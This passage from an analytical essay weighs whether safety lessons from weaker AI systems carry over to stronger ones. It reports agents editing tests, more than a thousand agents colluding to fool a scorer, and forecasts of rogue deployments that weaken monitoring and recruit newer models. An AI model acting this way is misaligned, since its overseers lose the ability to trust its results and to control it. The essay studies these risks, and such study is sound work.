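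Some of his critics reply that experiments on weaker systems are valuable. He does not deny this, but he claims that developers will not learn enough from them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers can still learn from failures that do not end humanity. For instance, they might catch an AI trying to take over before it is able to. Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's experiment with a planted flaw, has similarly argued that models may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which gives developers time to study the problem.

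The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Space probes do not settle this, because many work at the first attempt, including Viking 1, which landed safely and operated for six years before the fatal update. Yudkowsky would answer that NASA's engineers understood their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs. There is evidence from AI on both sides, though neither case involved a model that could have won. The advice experiment supports Carlsmith, since a lesson learned in simple conversations carried over to agents with tools. Mythos 5 supports Yudkowsky, since a stronger model failed in a way that Anthropic's tests had not predicted.

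### The breach as a warning

Carlsmith's argument depends on developers noticing the smaller failures. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, doubts they always will. In August, giving her own views, she called the breach a major warning that might be the last clear one.

Cotra compared the breach with the reward hacking that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on ways to fool the scorer. Some agreed to risk failing their own tasks so the group could learn something. She wrote that, relative to those earlier cases, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

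Cotra forecast that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. She was not predicting a takeover in that time, but such agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed over more of its work to them. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were concentrating on the automatic scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have done more to hide.

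Her 50 per cent estimate is a judgement about a distance nobody can measure, and two incidents are not enough to establish a trend. An agent that breaks rules to raise its score might not seek control of a company. Her point about detection is stronger, because staff at OpenAI saw parts of the problem in May and June and still did not understand it, although the agents were writing openly to one another. If later agents hide their work, developers may never see the failures they most need to study.

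Gray Swan is more optimistic about what small failures reveal. It warns in a report that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems, as quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). This is plausible, and Anthropic's finding that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment supports it. But a model that does not cheat on minor tasks could still cause serious harm when more is at stake.

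### What would count as evidence

If Carlsmith is right, fixes made on weaker models should mostly keep working on stronger ones, including in situations that developers held back from training. Developers should also catch models' deliberate attempts to escape control while those attempts are still clumsy. His view would be less plausible if developers had to fix the same problems again in each stronger model, or if they kept learning of serious incidents from the victims.

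Yudkowsky gives good behaviour in weaker models much less weight than bad behaviour. This is reasonable in his example of a loan, because someone who steals ten dollars should not be trusted with a billion, but repaying the ten proves very little. It can still look like a way of avoiding refutation, as Barnett and colleagues complain. By his reasoning, better evidence would be a theory that correctly predicted new kinds of failure in stronger models before anyone trained them, or interpretability tools that could show what a model would do with real power.

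Researchers could also lead a model to believe it could seize control, then see whether it tries. If it does, they can study the attempt safely. If it does not, they need to know whether it believed them, which is becoming harder to determine as newer models more often say they are being tested.

Cotra's six-month forecast is easier to check because it has an end date, late February 2027. By then, developers could ask their strongest agents to set up a hidden deployment inside a copy of the company's systems, with the usual monitoring switched on. If the agents repeatedly failed despite a serious effort, the forecast would look too pessimistic. An absence of reported cases would be much weaker evidence, because the company would not have found a successful hidden deployment.
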